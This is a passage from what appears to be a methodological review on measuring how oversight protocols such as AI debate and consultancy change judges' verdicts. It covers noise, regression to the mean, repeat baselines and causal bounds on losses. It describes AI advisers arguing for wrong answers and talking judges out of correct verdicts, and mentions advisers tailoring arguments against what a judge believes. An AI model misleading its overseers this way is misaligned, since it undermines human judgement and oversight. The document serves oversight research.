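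The judge's behaviour is still the better basis for counting gains and losses, because an oversight protocol has to improve on the verdict the judge would have given alone. Hidden knowledge matters more for explaining a gain, since an adviser may have taught the judge something new or only prompted the judge to use existing knowledge.

### The majority of a panel

*Jagged Judges* tested whether agreement among several models could identify verdicts likely to flip under pressure. It measured the size of the majority among nine models' first verdicts on each item. Verdicts flipped more often on items with smaller majorities, with a correlation that averaged 0.59 in magnitude. The correlation was weaker for a single model's consistency, at 0.42 across repeated runs and 0.37 when the order of the arguments changed.

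A panel of models is useful for finding difficult items, but it is a poor way to decide what a particular judge knows. Simhi and colleagues compared models in pairs and found that, of the questions at least one model knew, both knew about 64% in one set and 82% in another. If a weak judge misses an item that eight stronger models get right, that judge doesn't know the answer, and correcting the judge's answer is a real gain. The panel's majority answer is the natural baseline only when the panel itself is the judge, as in the group discussions that Li and colleagues ran.

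### Solving a problem or grading a solution

When the judge's job is to grade a proposed solution, "unassisted" can mean that the judge solves the problem alone or that the judge grades the solution without hearing any argument about it. Solving and grading are different skills. Someone who can't find the factors of a large number can easily check two proposed factors by multiplying them, and a good programmer may miss a bug in someone else's code.

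In Elasky and colleagues' tests, the models used as advisers solved 60% to 74% of the problems but scored 76% to 91% when grading solutions. The gap can be far larger for a judge. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, so a rule based on solving would count nearly nine in ten as unknown. The stronger model whose solutions it graded solved about 62% of them, so Gemini 3 Flash could have graded about 62% correctly just by accepting every solution.

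Grading performance doesn't reliably follow from solving ability either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had eight models sit a Thai bar exam and then grade essays from it. Their exam results did not predict how stable their grading was, though the comparison covered only 15 graded answers.

The effect of an adviser's arguments should be measured against how well the judge grades the same solution without them, so that only the arguments change. If the baseline were instead the judge solving the question alone, some apparent gains would come from seeing a solution.

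A grading baseline also has a weakness, because it depends on whether the judge tends to accept or reject solutions. A judge who accepts everything counts as knowing the answer for every correct solution and no wrong one, so a critic can produce gains only on wrong solutions and losses only on correct ones. In practice, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions, and adding a critic's opening statement raised the share it accepted by 33 percentage points. The opening statement mainly affected Qwen3.5-35B's judgments of wrong solutions, which it accepted 35 percentage points less often.

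How well a judge does alone also depends on its instructions. When Elasky and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-35B a simpler prompt with fewer demands to be sceptical, its grading score without any argument rose from 66 to 75, on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Its score with the critic's opening was 85 under both prompts, so the critic's apparent benefit fell from about 19 points to 10.

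The unassisted run should also give the judge the same chance to reason and the same answer format as the assisted run. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models knew 10% to 20% of facts only when they could reason before answering. Asking for a fact in reverse made most models worse at producing the answer, but no worse at picking it from a list. If a judge answers immediately when alone but reasons at length after a debate, the debate will get credit for some gains that reasoning alone would have produced.

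### Partly known items

Estimates of how many questions fall between known and unknown vary widely. Simhi and colleagues put fewer than 6% of questions there, while Gekhman and colleagues put 40%. They used different models and questions, but the number of attempts probably matters too. Gekhman and colleagues used 170 answers per question, with varied prompts, which leaves many more chances for a mix of right and wrong answers than the six used by Simhi and colleagues.

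Leaving out questions the judge only half knows separates the remaining groups more clearly, but it is also likely to lower the loss rate. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used only the HighlyKnown and Unknown grades in its main experiments, which tested how training on new facts damages old ones. In an appendix, it reports that accuracy fell by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts, from 64% to 43%, and by about 13 points on HighlyKnown facts. An adviser's argument differs from training, but it may well also overturn half-known answers more easily than well-known ones.

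The single-answer rule keeps these items but sorts them partly by chance. An item that the judge gets right 70% of the time will count as known in about seven runs out of ten. Because of regression to the mean, the judge will get some of the items counted as known wrong on the next attempt, with or without an adviser. Treating partly known items as a separate group avoids both problems, provided the net change is still calculated over all items.

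### Wrong answer labels

Every rule also relies on the answer key. If the key is wrong, a judge who gives the true answer without help is counted as not knowing it, and an adviser who then talks the judge into the key's false answer is credited with a gain.

A few wrong labels can distort the results for a good judge. Suppose a judge gives the true answer to 95 of 100 two-option questions, but the answer key is wrong on four of those 95. The judge scores 91%, and four of the nine questions counted as "unknown" are ones it got right. A protocol that always led the judge to the truth would score 96%, and its measured gain rate would be 56% instead of 100%, because it could gain only on the other five.

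Labels are wrong often enough to be worth checking. Debate transcripts led Elasky and colleagues to places in a programming benchmark where the tests didn't match the written task, and they built a corrected version. On open questions, the marking can be wrong. Simhi and colleagues reviewed 40 answers that their automatic comparison had marked wrong and found that one was essentially right. A narrow majority on a panel of models can also help identify bad labels, because questions that divide several strong models are often hard to label.

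### Beliefs about the topic

Carro and colleagues also sort the judges. They chose ten scientific and technological topics and wrote ten pairs of specific claims about each, one true and one false. They call judges with the correct general belief about a topic "grounded" and the others "erroneous". Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed would be erroneous on that topic and more likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. About half the judges start in each group, which makes it easier to compare experiments and to see whether debate works on people who are inclined to believe the false side.

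But a general belief only makes a specific answer more likely. A grounded judge can still get the claim about American policy wrong, and an erroneous judge can get it right. The change in accuracy within each group is therefore gains minus losses, so it can hide losses just as overall accuracy does.

The researchers also simulated the general belief for some of the AI judges. When one of these judges changes its answer, it may only have stopped following its assigned belief, not lost something it knew. The researchers' counts of changed answers on each specific claim don't depend on the two groups, but asking beforehand may influence the later answer.

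## How much of the apparent loss is noise?

When a judge gets an item right only some of the time, a loss can occur by chance even if the protocol has no effect. To separate chance losses from harm caused by the protocol, let p be the probability that the judge answers an item correctly alone, and q the probability that it does so under the protocol. The protocol harms the judge's accuracy on that item when q is lower than p.

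An experimenter who runs the judge once alone and once with the protocol sees one answer from each run, not the underlying probabilities p and q. If the runs are independent, the chance of recording a loss on an item is p(1 − q) and the chance of recording a gain is (1 − p)q. Averaging these over all items gives the expected loss share and gain share.

When a protocol does nothing, q equals p, and both shares equal the mean of p(1 − p). That is zero only if the judge is completely predictable on every item. It is largest when every p is 0.5, where a quarter of the items show a loss and another quarter show a gain. (The guessing judge of the previous section is the special case where every p is either 1 or 0.5.)

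Subtracting the expected loss from the expected gain leaves q − p, so the noise cancels out of the net change but remains in the separate gains and losses. This makes the split much more sensitive to noise than the accuracy figure it comes from.

### Fifty easy items and fifty hard ones

Suppose a judge alone has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 easy questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of 50 hard ones, and so gets 70 right on average. One protocol leaves these chances unchanged, and another changes the chance to 70% on every question.

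| | No effect: losses | No effect: gains | All items to 70%: losses | All items to 70%: gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy items | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| 50 hard items | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| **Total** | **17** | **17** | **21** | **21** |

The protocol that does nothing appears to overturn 17 of 70 known items, a loss rate of 24%, and to correct 17 of 30 unknown ones, a gain rate of 57%. Both effects are regression to the mean. The known items are 45 easy ones and 25 hard ones, and on a second attempt the judge gets about 40.5 of the easy ones and 12.5 of the hard ones right. Accuracy on these items drops from 100% to 76%, but it started at 100% only because the experimenter selected items the judge had got right. In general, expected accuracy on known items at the second attempt is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p, where p is the judge's probability of getting an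 item right.

The other protocol does real damage on the easy items, where it lowers the judge's accuracy by 20 percentage points, or ten correct answers. It adds ten correct answers on the hard items. Yet its loss count is only four higher than that of a protocol that does nothing, and four is about one standard deviation of the loss count in an experiment this size. Counting flips from a single run can therefore falsely suggest harm and can also hide real harm.

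Noise also inflates the ceiling, the accuracy a judge could reach with perfect sorting. For the protocol that does nothing, the ceiling formula gives 70 + 17 = 87 correct answers, although no way of sorting items could raise the judge's average above 70. For the other protocol, the formula gives 91, but the best achievable policy, which leaves the easy items to the judge and sends the hard ones through the protocol, gives 45 + 35 = 80.

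### Classifying on one run and measuring on another

Regression to the mean does its damage when the same answers decide which items are known and also serve as the baseline. The remedy is to use different runs for the two jobs:

1. Run the judge alone, and use only these runs to decide which items are known.
2. Run the judge alone again, and also under the protocol.
3. On the known items, compare the protocol run with the second unassisted run.

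If the protocol does nothing, the expected difference in accuracy between the last two runs is zero. The table applies this to the example, using increasingly strict rules for what counts as known.

| Rule for "known" | Items that pass | False drop if the protocol does nothing and the selecting runs are the baseline | Drop found by a fresh baseline if all items move to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1 time out of 1 | 70 | 24 points | 6 points |
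| Right 3 out of 3 | 43 | 16 points | 14 points |
| Right 5 out of 5 | 31 | 12 points | 18 points |
| Right 10 out of 10 | 17 | 10 points | 20 points |

Even requiring ten correct answers in a row leaves a false drop of 10 points if the experimenter reuses those answers as the baseline, because the judge gets easy items right only 90% of the time. A strict rule is still useful with a baseline taken from new answers. The estimated loss is then much closer to the 20 points the easy items really lost, because fewer hard items pass the rule and offset the drop. However, most of the easy items fail the rule too.

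Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, show how large the correction can be. They reanalysed SkillsBench, which tests coding agents with and without "skills", folders of instructions that an agent can open while working. Like an oversight experiment, it compares performance with and without help, which makes it tempting to count losses, but it has no judge or adviser. They grouped 7,554 runs into 1,421 pairs of one agent set-up and one task, with at most three runs per condition. Skills appeared to lower the score in 169 pairs, which is 12% of all pairs but 28% of the 598 in which the agent had succeeded at least once without the skill, so that its score could fall.

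To check the losses, they took the 1,202 pairs with at least two runs per condition and repeatedly set aside one run from each condition. They used the remaining runs to select the pairs where the agent scored at least 80% without skills. Skills lowered the score by 16.1 points on the runs used for selection, but by only 0.5 points on the runs set aside, with a 95% interval from a 4.0-point drop to a 3.1-point rise. Nearly all of the apparent harm to tasks the agents could already do was therefore regression to the mean.

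When Zhang and Long selected the pairs where skills had seemed to do harm, the average drop was 56.2 points on the runs used for selection and 9.9 points on the other runs, with an interval that excluded zero. So those pairs contained some real differences. Zhang and Long warn against reading the ratio of the two numbers as the fraction of losses that are real, because the group mixes different kinds of effect and failures may be correlated within a condition.

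The same reanalysis also shows that sorting items by their observed scores can make noise look like a gain. A simple filter that uses skills only where the agent scores below 80% without them seemed to add 2.9 points over always using them. On held-out runs, it added 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. For example, an item with a true success rate of 70% both with and without skills has a 34% chance of passing all three runs. When it does so without skills, the filter skips them and counts the item's score as 100%, so luck adds about 10 points on average. Choosing whichever condition had scored higher on each pair seemed to add 5.2 points but actually lost 1.6.

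### Running the judge twice without help

A repeat baseline is a second unassisted run on the same items. Comparing it with the first shows how many losses occur with no protocol at all, and the obvious next step is to subtract them. For each item, that gives

p(1 − q) − p(1 − p) = p(p − q)

The mean of p(p − q) is correctly zero when the protocol does nothing, but it measures a weighted drop, not the total harm. Damage to an item counts in proportion to p, and improvement on other items offsets it. In the example, the easy items contribute 50 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 9 and the hard ones contribute 50 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −5. The sum is 4, although the judge loses ten correct answers on the easy items under the protocol.

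The result can even be negative. Suppose a protocol lowers accuracy on the easy items from 90% to 80% and raises it on the hard ones from 50% to 90%. It produces 11.5 losses, fewer than the repeat baseline's 17, even though the judge gets five fewer easy items right. A protocol can therefore do harm without producing more losses than the repeat baseline. Comparing a protocol run with a fresh baseline on items classified by a single run has the same weakness, since it measures the same quantity.

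In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, so this too is not an oversight experiment. As a control, they evaluated an untrained copy of the model Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with one greedy answer per problem each time. The copy appeared to lose 9 problems and learn 6. A reader who didn't know the copy was untrained might have concluded that training had caused a net loss.

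Even greedy answers can change between runs, because servers process many requests together, which can slightly alter the model's arithmetic. When Xu and colleagues sent 64 requests at a time, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between runs, compared with 4 when they sent one at a time. To deal with this, they drew 128 answers per problem and recorded a change only when the success rate moved clearly from one side of 50% to the other. This reduced the frozen model's 9 losses and 6 gains to 1 loss and no gains.

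Real losses were clear once the noise was controlled. On 1,163 problems chosen to be near the limit of the model's ability, two forms of self-training caused the model to lose 106 and 88 problems it had previously solved, while a frozen model typically appeared to lose 8. More than half of the losses from self-training were larger than any shift the frozen model had shown in 20 comparisons. In the run with 106 losses, average accuracy rose by 5.6 points.

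A repeat baseline is itself noisy, so one repeat may not be enough. Xu and colleagues also tested a rule for counting problems as newly solvable. Its false-alarm rate was 0 out of 25 in a single frozen comparison, but 5.8% across 110 of them. Estimates based on four baseline runs still ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and they stabilized only with about nine runs.

### How often model judges flip

Several studies have rerun AI judges on identical material. None of them tests an oversight protocol, because the judge compares two answers without an adviser, but they show how much noise a repeat baseline is likely to reveal.

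Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge the same pairs of answers 50 times, on 29 tasks where both answers were good. On average, 13.6% of verdicts departed from the judge's majority verdict. Two runs disagree with each other more often than that, because either one can depart from the majority. If a judge splits 86 to 14 on an item, two runs disagree 24% of the time, with half of the disagreements appearing as losses and half as gains. The rate of departure also varied by task, from an average of 2.9% on about half the tasks to 23.6% on the rest. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero lowered the overall average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

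Newer judges also differ a great deal in how often they flip. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 0.13% of verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped on between 5% and 10% across the benchmarks. Gemini's rate was about 40% on the items where it ever changed its verdict, which implies that it did so on roughly one item in eight (own calculation). Overall rankings hardly changed, since Gemini picked the same leading models in all ten runs. The p-and-q model predicts this, because flips in opposite directions cancel in an average.

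*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) provides the closest match to an oversight baseline, because one of its benchmarks has objectively correct answers. Norman and colleagues ran 17 judges three to five times on that benchmark's 350 items at temperature zero. On average, 95% of verdicts matched the judge's majority verdict on the same item, ranging from 91.9% for GLM-5 to 98.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 5% of verdicts depart from the majority, a protocol that does nothing would show a loss share of up to 4.75% (own calculation). For a judge who is right 80% of the time, that is a loss rate of about 6%. The models' extended reasoning was turned off, so these figures may not apply to judges who reason at length.

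### What the repeat run has to match

A second unassisted run removes only the noise it shares with the protocol run. In tests by Norman and colleagues, 98.7% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts matched its majority verdict, but swapping the order of the two answers changed 36.7% of its verdicts. If an experimenter lists the answers in one order when the judge is alone and in the other order after a debate, many of those flips will look like effects of the debate, and a repeat baseline in the original order won't reveal the mistake. The simplest precaution is to use the same order, or the same mix of orders, in every condition.

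A second look can change accuracy by itself. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a model solve a problem, revise their answers over two further rounds and vote. Again there was no separate judge. In the debate condition each copy read the others' reasoning, in another it saw only its own previous answer, and in a third it read reasoning about unrelated problems. On hard arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B got 25.6% right in a single attempt, 58.8% with debate, 61.0% by revising alone and 63.2% with the unrelated reasoning. Comparing debate only with a plain repeat of the first attempt would have credited debate with an improvement that the model also made without it.

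The same controls can also show that a loss is real. In debates between copies of Ministral-3-8B, a copy with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. The group got 20.7% of problems right after debate, compared with 48.3% when the copies revised their answers without the others' reasoning, so exchanging reasoning caused much of the loss. In an oversight experiment, the equivalent controls would be to have the judge reconsider without any arguments, or after reading a transcript about another question.

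The formula p(1 − p) assumes that a judge's two answers are independent. Carro and colleagues ask the same judge before and after a debate, and a person who remembers their first answer may stick to it. A protocol with no effect would then produce fewer flips than the formula predicts. A suitable repeat baseline would ask the judge twice with the same delay and no debate in between.

### Shuffling the condition labels

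The third remedy uses the runs an experimenter already has. For each item, the experimenter pools the assisted and unassisted answers, randomly reassigns the labels, and counts the losses again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how many losses to expect if assistance had no effect. Zhang and Long did this and got an expected count of 328 losses, with a central range of 302 to 353. They observed only 169.

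As Zhang and Long point out, the 169 losses may still include real harm, since many helpful skills and a few harmful ones could produce the same total. The shuffled count is also likely to be high, because shuffling can turn real gains into apparent losses. If an agent fails all three runs without a skill and passes all three with it, shuffling turns this gain into a loss half the time. A protocol's large real gains therefore raise its noise estimate, so the shuffled count is not the number of losses that a repeat baseline would find.

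With one run per condition, shuffling each item's two answers between conditions doesn't measure noise. Items where the two answers agree never change, and every other item becomes a loss or a gain with equal chance, so the expected number of shuffled losses is half the number of flips. For the protocol that moved every item to 70%, that is 21, exactly the number observed, so the test detects no problem. It only tests whether losses and gains are equal in number, which the net change already shows.

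The same thing can happen with many runs if the experimenter shuffles them in blocks. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared versions of two language models, with no judge or adviser, on 2,000 exam questions with ten answers per question. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, 306 questions showed reliable improvement and 254 showed reliable deterioration. Cacioli shuffled the version labels in blocks and found that chance could produce up to 299 of either, so the 254 deteriorations were within the range expected from chance. But tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changes also gives an upper limit of about 299 (own calculation). The shuffle therefore probably tested only whether improvements outnumbered deteriorations, so it is weak evidence that the deteriorations were noise.

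Shuffling is more informative when the experimenter relabels individual runs within each item, and does so separately for items that other runs have classified as known. Among the easy items in the example, the second protocol produces 13.5 losses and 3.5 gains, a difference that was obscured when the easy and hard items were pooled. Shuffling can also show whether a filter creates an apparent gain. The filter that seemed to add 2.9 points to the skills data also seemed to add 4.5 points after Zhang and Long had shuffled the data to remove any effect of the skills.

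### Estimating each item's probabilities

With enough runs, an experimenter can estimate p and q for each item instead of counting flips. Cacioli adapted a method from clinical psychology, where researchers ask whether a patient's score has changed by more than the test's measurement error. For the two versions of Llama, Cacioli compared the verdict based on ten answers per question with the verdict based on one greedy answer. The greedy answers flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) showed no reliable change. Of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, the greedy answers missed 179 (42%). The abstract describes the 25% as a share of unchanged questions, but according to the counts it is a share of flagged questions. The 83 questions are about 5% of the unchanged ones (own calculation).

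The method probably counts too many changes as reliable on questions that a model answers inconsistently. It uses one margin of error for every question, so in the Llama comparison a shift of two answers out of ten counted as reliable. For a question that both versions get right half the time, the standard error of the difference between two sets of ten answers is 22 percentage points, which is larger than that shift. Cacioli also left out questions on which both versions scored 0% or both scored 100%, so a question the old version always got right stayed in the analysis only if the new version got it wrong at least once. This exaggerates how often accuracy fell on questions the old version answered well.

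With estimated probabilities, total harm could be measured directly as the mean of p − q across all items, counting items where q is higher as zero. In the example, this is 10 answers per 100 for the protocol that moves everything to 70%. But noise inflates this measure too, because chance makes q look lower than p on some items and the measure doesn't subtract apparent gains on others. A protocol that does nothing scores 17 with one run per condition, about 7 with ten, and about 2 with a hundred. The estimate therefore needs its own repeat baseline with the same number of runs.

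The number of runs also limits which effects an experimenter can detect. Zhang and Long found no task on which skills did statistically significant harm, but they estimate that with three runs per condition in each of 18 set-ups, a task would have to lose about 24 points before a test was likely to detect the loss. Ten runs per condition would lower that to about 13 points. It makes sense to add runs on items where the judge's verdict varies from run to run. Yagubyan found that three trials were enough to establish the majority verdict with 95% reliability on stable tasks, but even 50 were too few on unstable ones. The losses on the items identified as unstable should then be measured with a separate set of runs.

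## What if the same judge cannot answer both ways?

Repeat baselines and held-out runs suit AI judges, which start each new session with no memory of the last. A person remembers the first answer and can't unread a debate, so experimenters with human judges choose among three designs:

- **Before and after:** each person answers an item, goes through the protocol and answers the same item again.
- **Separate groups:** some people answer the items alone, and other people answer them under the protocol.
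- **Swapped items:** each person answers half the items alone and a matched half under the protocol, while a second group does the reverse.

Only the before-and-after design records two answers from the same person to the same item, which lets the experimenter count gains and losses directly. But giving the first answer may change the second.

### Commitment to a first answer

*Who Goes First?*, by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings with help from an AI tool. Eleven saw the tool's results together with the image. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the results, and afterwards they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. They reported 65% of the findings the tool flagged, compared with 71% for the first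 group.

On the findings with the most reliable labels, the radiologists who answered first were less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). If those differences are real, stating a first answer reduced both gains and losses. Overall accuracy was 90% in one group and 91% in the other, so the choice of design could change the split considerably while changing the net effect little. These estimates are imprecise because the study had only 19 participants.

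People aren't always so committed to their first answer. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) abandoned their first choice 42.9% of the time when the AI disagreed. The odds of switching fell by 18% with each doubling of the time they had spent on that choice, so asking judges to think hard about their unassisted answers might make them less likely to change those answers.

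Research on numerical estimates is mixed on whether people follow advice less after making their own estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that people move their estimates 39% of the way towards an adviser's on average, where 50% would be sensible if the two estimates were equally good. Anchoring on the first estimate may be part of the reason, but *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists another possible reason, that people know their own reasons and not the adviser's. This would also hold back a judge who had never stated an answer. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared the two orders directly in five studies and found that people who saw the advice first pushed away from it and ended up near it less often than people who made their own estimate first. An experimenter therefore can't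 correct a before-and-after result by assuming that commitment hides some fixed fraction of the flips.

Whether the effect is a distortion is also debatable. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who answered before seeing the AI's advice were less easily misled by it. They may have been defending their answers or comparing the advice with them, and the experiment did not measure which. The before-and-after design measures the right thing if judges in real use will also answer before they hear the advisers, but probably not if they will go straight into the debate.

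Memory helps by suppressing chance flips. Participants in *What's the Difference?* (2026) changed their diagnosis in only 1.2% of the trials where an AI system confirmed it, and took an average of 2.7 seconds to make the final decision. They were presumably repeating their answer rather than working it out again, so a low flip rate here doesn't mean the judge knew the answers.

By the second answer, the judge has also seen the item twice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 35 radiologists read 50 chest X-rays without AI predictions and then again with them. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, notes that this comparison combines the effect of the AI with the effect of seeing the case twice. The reconsideration control described earlier would separate the two effects.

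### Never asking the same question twice

With separate groups, judges have no first answer to defend or remember. The experimenter learns the unassisted accuracy a from one group and the assisted accuracy b from the other, but never sees how any one person would have answered in the other condition. Differences in skill between the groups also add noise to the comparison, so this design needs many participants. Agarwal and colleagues decided against it because radiologists are expensive.

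Most of their radiologists, 159 of the 227, instead read 15 new patients in each of four conditions (with and without AI predictions, with and without the patient's history). Comparing each judge with themselves removes most of the difference in skill, but whatever a judge learns in one condition can carry over into the next. Randomising the order spreads that effect across the conditions. The radiologists got faster over time, but their work showed no order effect on quality.

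Neither design records a flip, and inferring one by pairing answers is a mistake. An experimenter might pair each item a person answered alone with a matched item the same person answered under the protocol, and count "right, then wrong" as a loss. If the person has a 70% chance of being right on every item and the protocol does nothing, 21% of the pairs will look like losses. Pairing one person's unassisted answer with another person's assisted answer to the same item has a similar problem, because differences between the two people look like effects of the protocol.

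In a variant of the swap, people judge the same items again after a "washout" long enough for them to forget the items. Another 33 of the radiologists read 60 patient cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. Their assessments moved towards the AI's prediction when they saw it in the current session, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier one, which suggests that they had forgotten the prediction.

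It is uncertain how long a washout has to be. In *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018) cite studies of medical images in which two days was too short to remove conscious memory and 50 days was enough. The median gap in the 68 experiments they reviewed was 14 days. Fifteen of those experiments showed at least one condition at the same point in the order to every participant, so any memory would favour the same condition each time. A debate is probably easier to remember than a chest X-ray, so debate experiments would need longer gaps.

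Long gaps between sessions cause other problems. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 17 of 68 participants didn't come back after 28 days, and *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* warns that a clinician's diagnostic criteria may drift during the gap. Once judges forget their earlier answers, their answers can also flip by chance again, so the experimenter needs a third, unassisted session as a repeat baseline.

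### What two averages can reveal

When an experiment yields only a and b, it still limits the loss share. Only answers that are right alone can be lost, so the loss share is at most a. Every loss is a wrong answer under the protocol, so it is also at most 1 − b. At the other end, the loss share minus the gain share is a − b. Since the gain share can't be negative, the loss share is at least a − b, and it can't be below zero either. Together:

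max(0, a − b) ≤ loss share ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

For a judge who goes from 60% to 65%, the loss share can be anything from 0 to 35%, and the gain share is 5 points higher, from 5% to 40%. Protocols A and B, with loss shares of 2% and 20%, both fit these scores. So does a protocol that, on 100 questions, overturns 35 of the judge's 60 right answers and corrects all 40 wrong ones. More participants would make the 60% and 65% estimates more precise, but they wouldn't narrow this range.

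The lower limit on losses is informative only when accuracy falls. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), separate groups answered with and without AI advice. When nothing was at stake, accuracy was about 17 points lower with the advice. At least about 17% of answers must then be losses, provided that "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer. If the average excludes those replies, the two accuracies cover different questions and the limit does not hold.

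The upper limit is usually too pessimistic. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss share reaches it only if no answer would be right both ways, or none would be wrong both ways. The paper proposes the milder assumption that the two outcomes are not negatively correlated. Here, this means that a judge who is right alone is at least as likely to be right under the protocol as a judge who is wrong alone. The loss share is then at most a(1 − b), or 21% in the example. The assumption is plausible for most protocols, but it could fail if an adviser tailors its arguments to contradict what each judge already believes.

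### Narrowing the limits item by item

An experimenter with several people in each condition also has an average for each item, and can calculate the limits for each item or group of items before combining them. In the noise example, the judge's accuracy under the protocol falls from 90% to 70% on the 50 easy items and rises from 50% to 70% on the 50 hard ones.

| | Alone (a) | Protocol (b) | Lowest loss share | Highest loss share |
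|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items pooled | 70% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Easy items | 90% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Hard items | 50% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| **Average of easy and hard** | | | **10%** | **30%** |

The pooled averages are consistent with no losses, but averaging the easy and hard items separately rules that out, because accuracy on the easy items fell by 20 points and gains on the hard items can't offset that fall. If we also assume that a judge's two answers aren't negatively correlated within each group, the range of possible losses shrinks to 10–21%.

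The upper limit didn't change in the table because 30% of answers are wrong under the protocol in both groups. It can change a lot when items are more predictable. If accuracy is 90% on half the items and 10% on the other half, both with and without the protocol, pooled accuracy is 50% in both cases, which allows a loss share of up to 50%. Calculating the limit separately for each half lowers it to 10%.

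The lower limit of 10% equals the total harm calculated earlier from each item's probabilities. With the true averages, chance flips alone can't raise this limit above zero, because a judge who is merely inconsistent has the same accuracy in both conditions. They can, however, raise the upper limit above zero. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) makes the related point that when outcomes are partly random, a treatment can have a positive probability of harming even people whose chance of recovery it improves.

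### The fraction negatively affected

These limits come from causal statistics, and Kallus (2022) covers them in general form in *What's the Harm?*. Kallus studies the "fraction negatively affected", the share of people who would have a good outcome without a treatment and a bad one with it. If the treatment is an oversight protocol and a good outcome is a right answer, this fraction is the loss share.

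Kallus proves that even a perfectly randomised experiment with unlimited data can't determine this fraction unless, within almost every group of similar cases, everybody has the same outcome in at least one of the conditions. For example, if everybody gets an item right alone, any wrong answer to it under the protocol must be a loss. Otherwise the data give only a range, which Kallus obtains by applying the limits above within each group and averaging the results. The range is "sharp", meaning that no narrower one follows from the data without further assumptions.

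Groups are defined by covariates, which are facts recorded before the treatment. These could include the item, its topic, the judge's prior belief about it and the judge's skill. Skill has to be measured on other items, as Martin does, to avoid regression to the mean.

Covariates help more when they predict the outcomes better. In a simulation by Kallus, the range shrinks from 0–50% to exactly 25% as the covariates become fully predictive. With real data, the improvement can be much smaller. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) estimates limits on the share of people for whom microcredit reduced business profits. Covariates raised the lower limit from 0.8% to 24.9% in Egypt, but only from 0.6% to 1.2% in Bosnia.

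Small samples inflate the lower limit, just as they inflate the measure of total harm. Kallus's remedy resembles the held-out runs described earlier. It uses one part of the data to find the groups where accuracy seems to fall and another part to measure the fall. Choosing the wrong groups makes the limit too low but not too high, apart from sampling error, because losses on any set of items are at least as large as the net drop on that set.

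Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that compared standard benefits for unemployed people with publicly and privately run job counselling. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the share of people who found work within six months, so a policymaker might reasonably have made the change. The lower limit on the fraction harmed was zero without covariates, but with them both the limit and its confidence bound were above zero. This means that some people who would have found work with private counselling would not have found it with public counselling.

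### Why a zero average is not harmless

Suppose half of a website's users click when shown the old version, and half click when shown the new one. As Kallus points out, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who wouldn't have clicked and put off every user who would have. Similarly, Gemini Pro 1.0 scored about the same with and without debate, but those scores alone don't show whether debate changed few of its answers or corrected about as many as it spoiled.

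In the radiology experiment, AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them and they moved towards its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found that assistance helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who had been uncertain without the AI and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there. This second pattern may partly be regression to the mean. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this, because the prediction is the same whether or not the radiologist sees it.

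Even a lower limit well above zero doesn't identify who was harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average outcome fell, but some people in those groups may still have gained.

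## What happens to human judges?

Two experiments with human judges used the before-and-after design, so their flips can be counted. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues used claims about science and technology. Both compared debate with assigned consultancy, in which a single adviser (the consultant) is wrong half the time. In both, debate and consultancy corrected similar shares of the wrong answers, but consultancy's loss rate was two to four times that of debate.

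### Consultancy on COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges online. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptics, who believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. A judge read a claim, such as that pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness. The judge marked it true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then answered again after three rounds of discussion with GPT-4o as the adviser. The adviser could cite sources, but the judge couldn't look them up. Each protocol had 448 sessions, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

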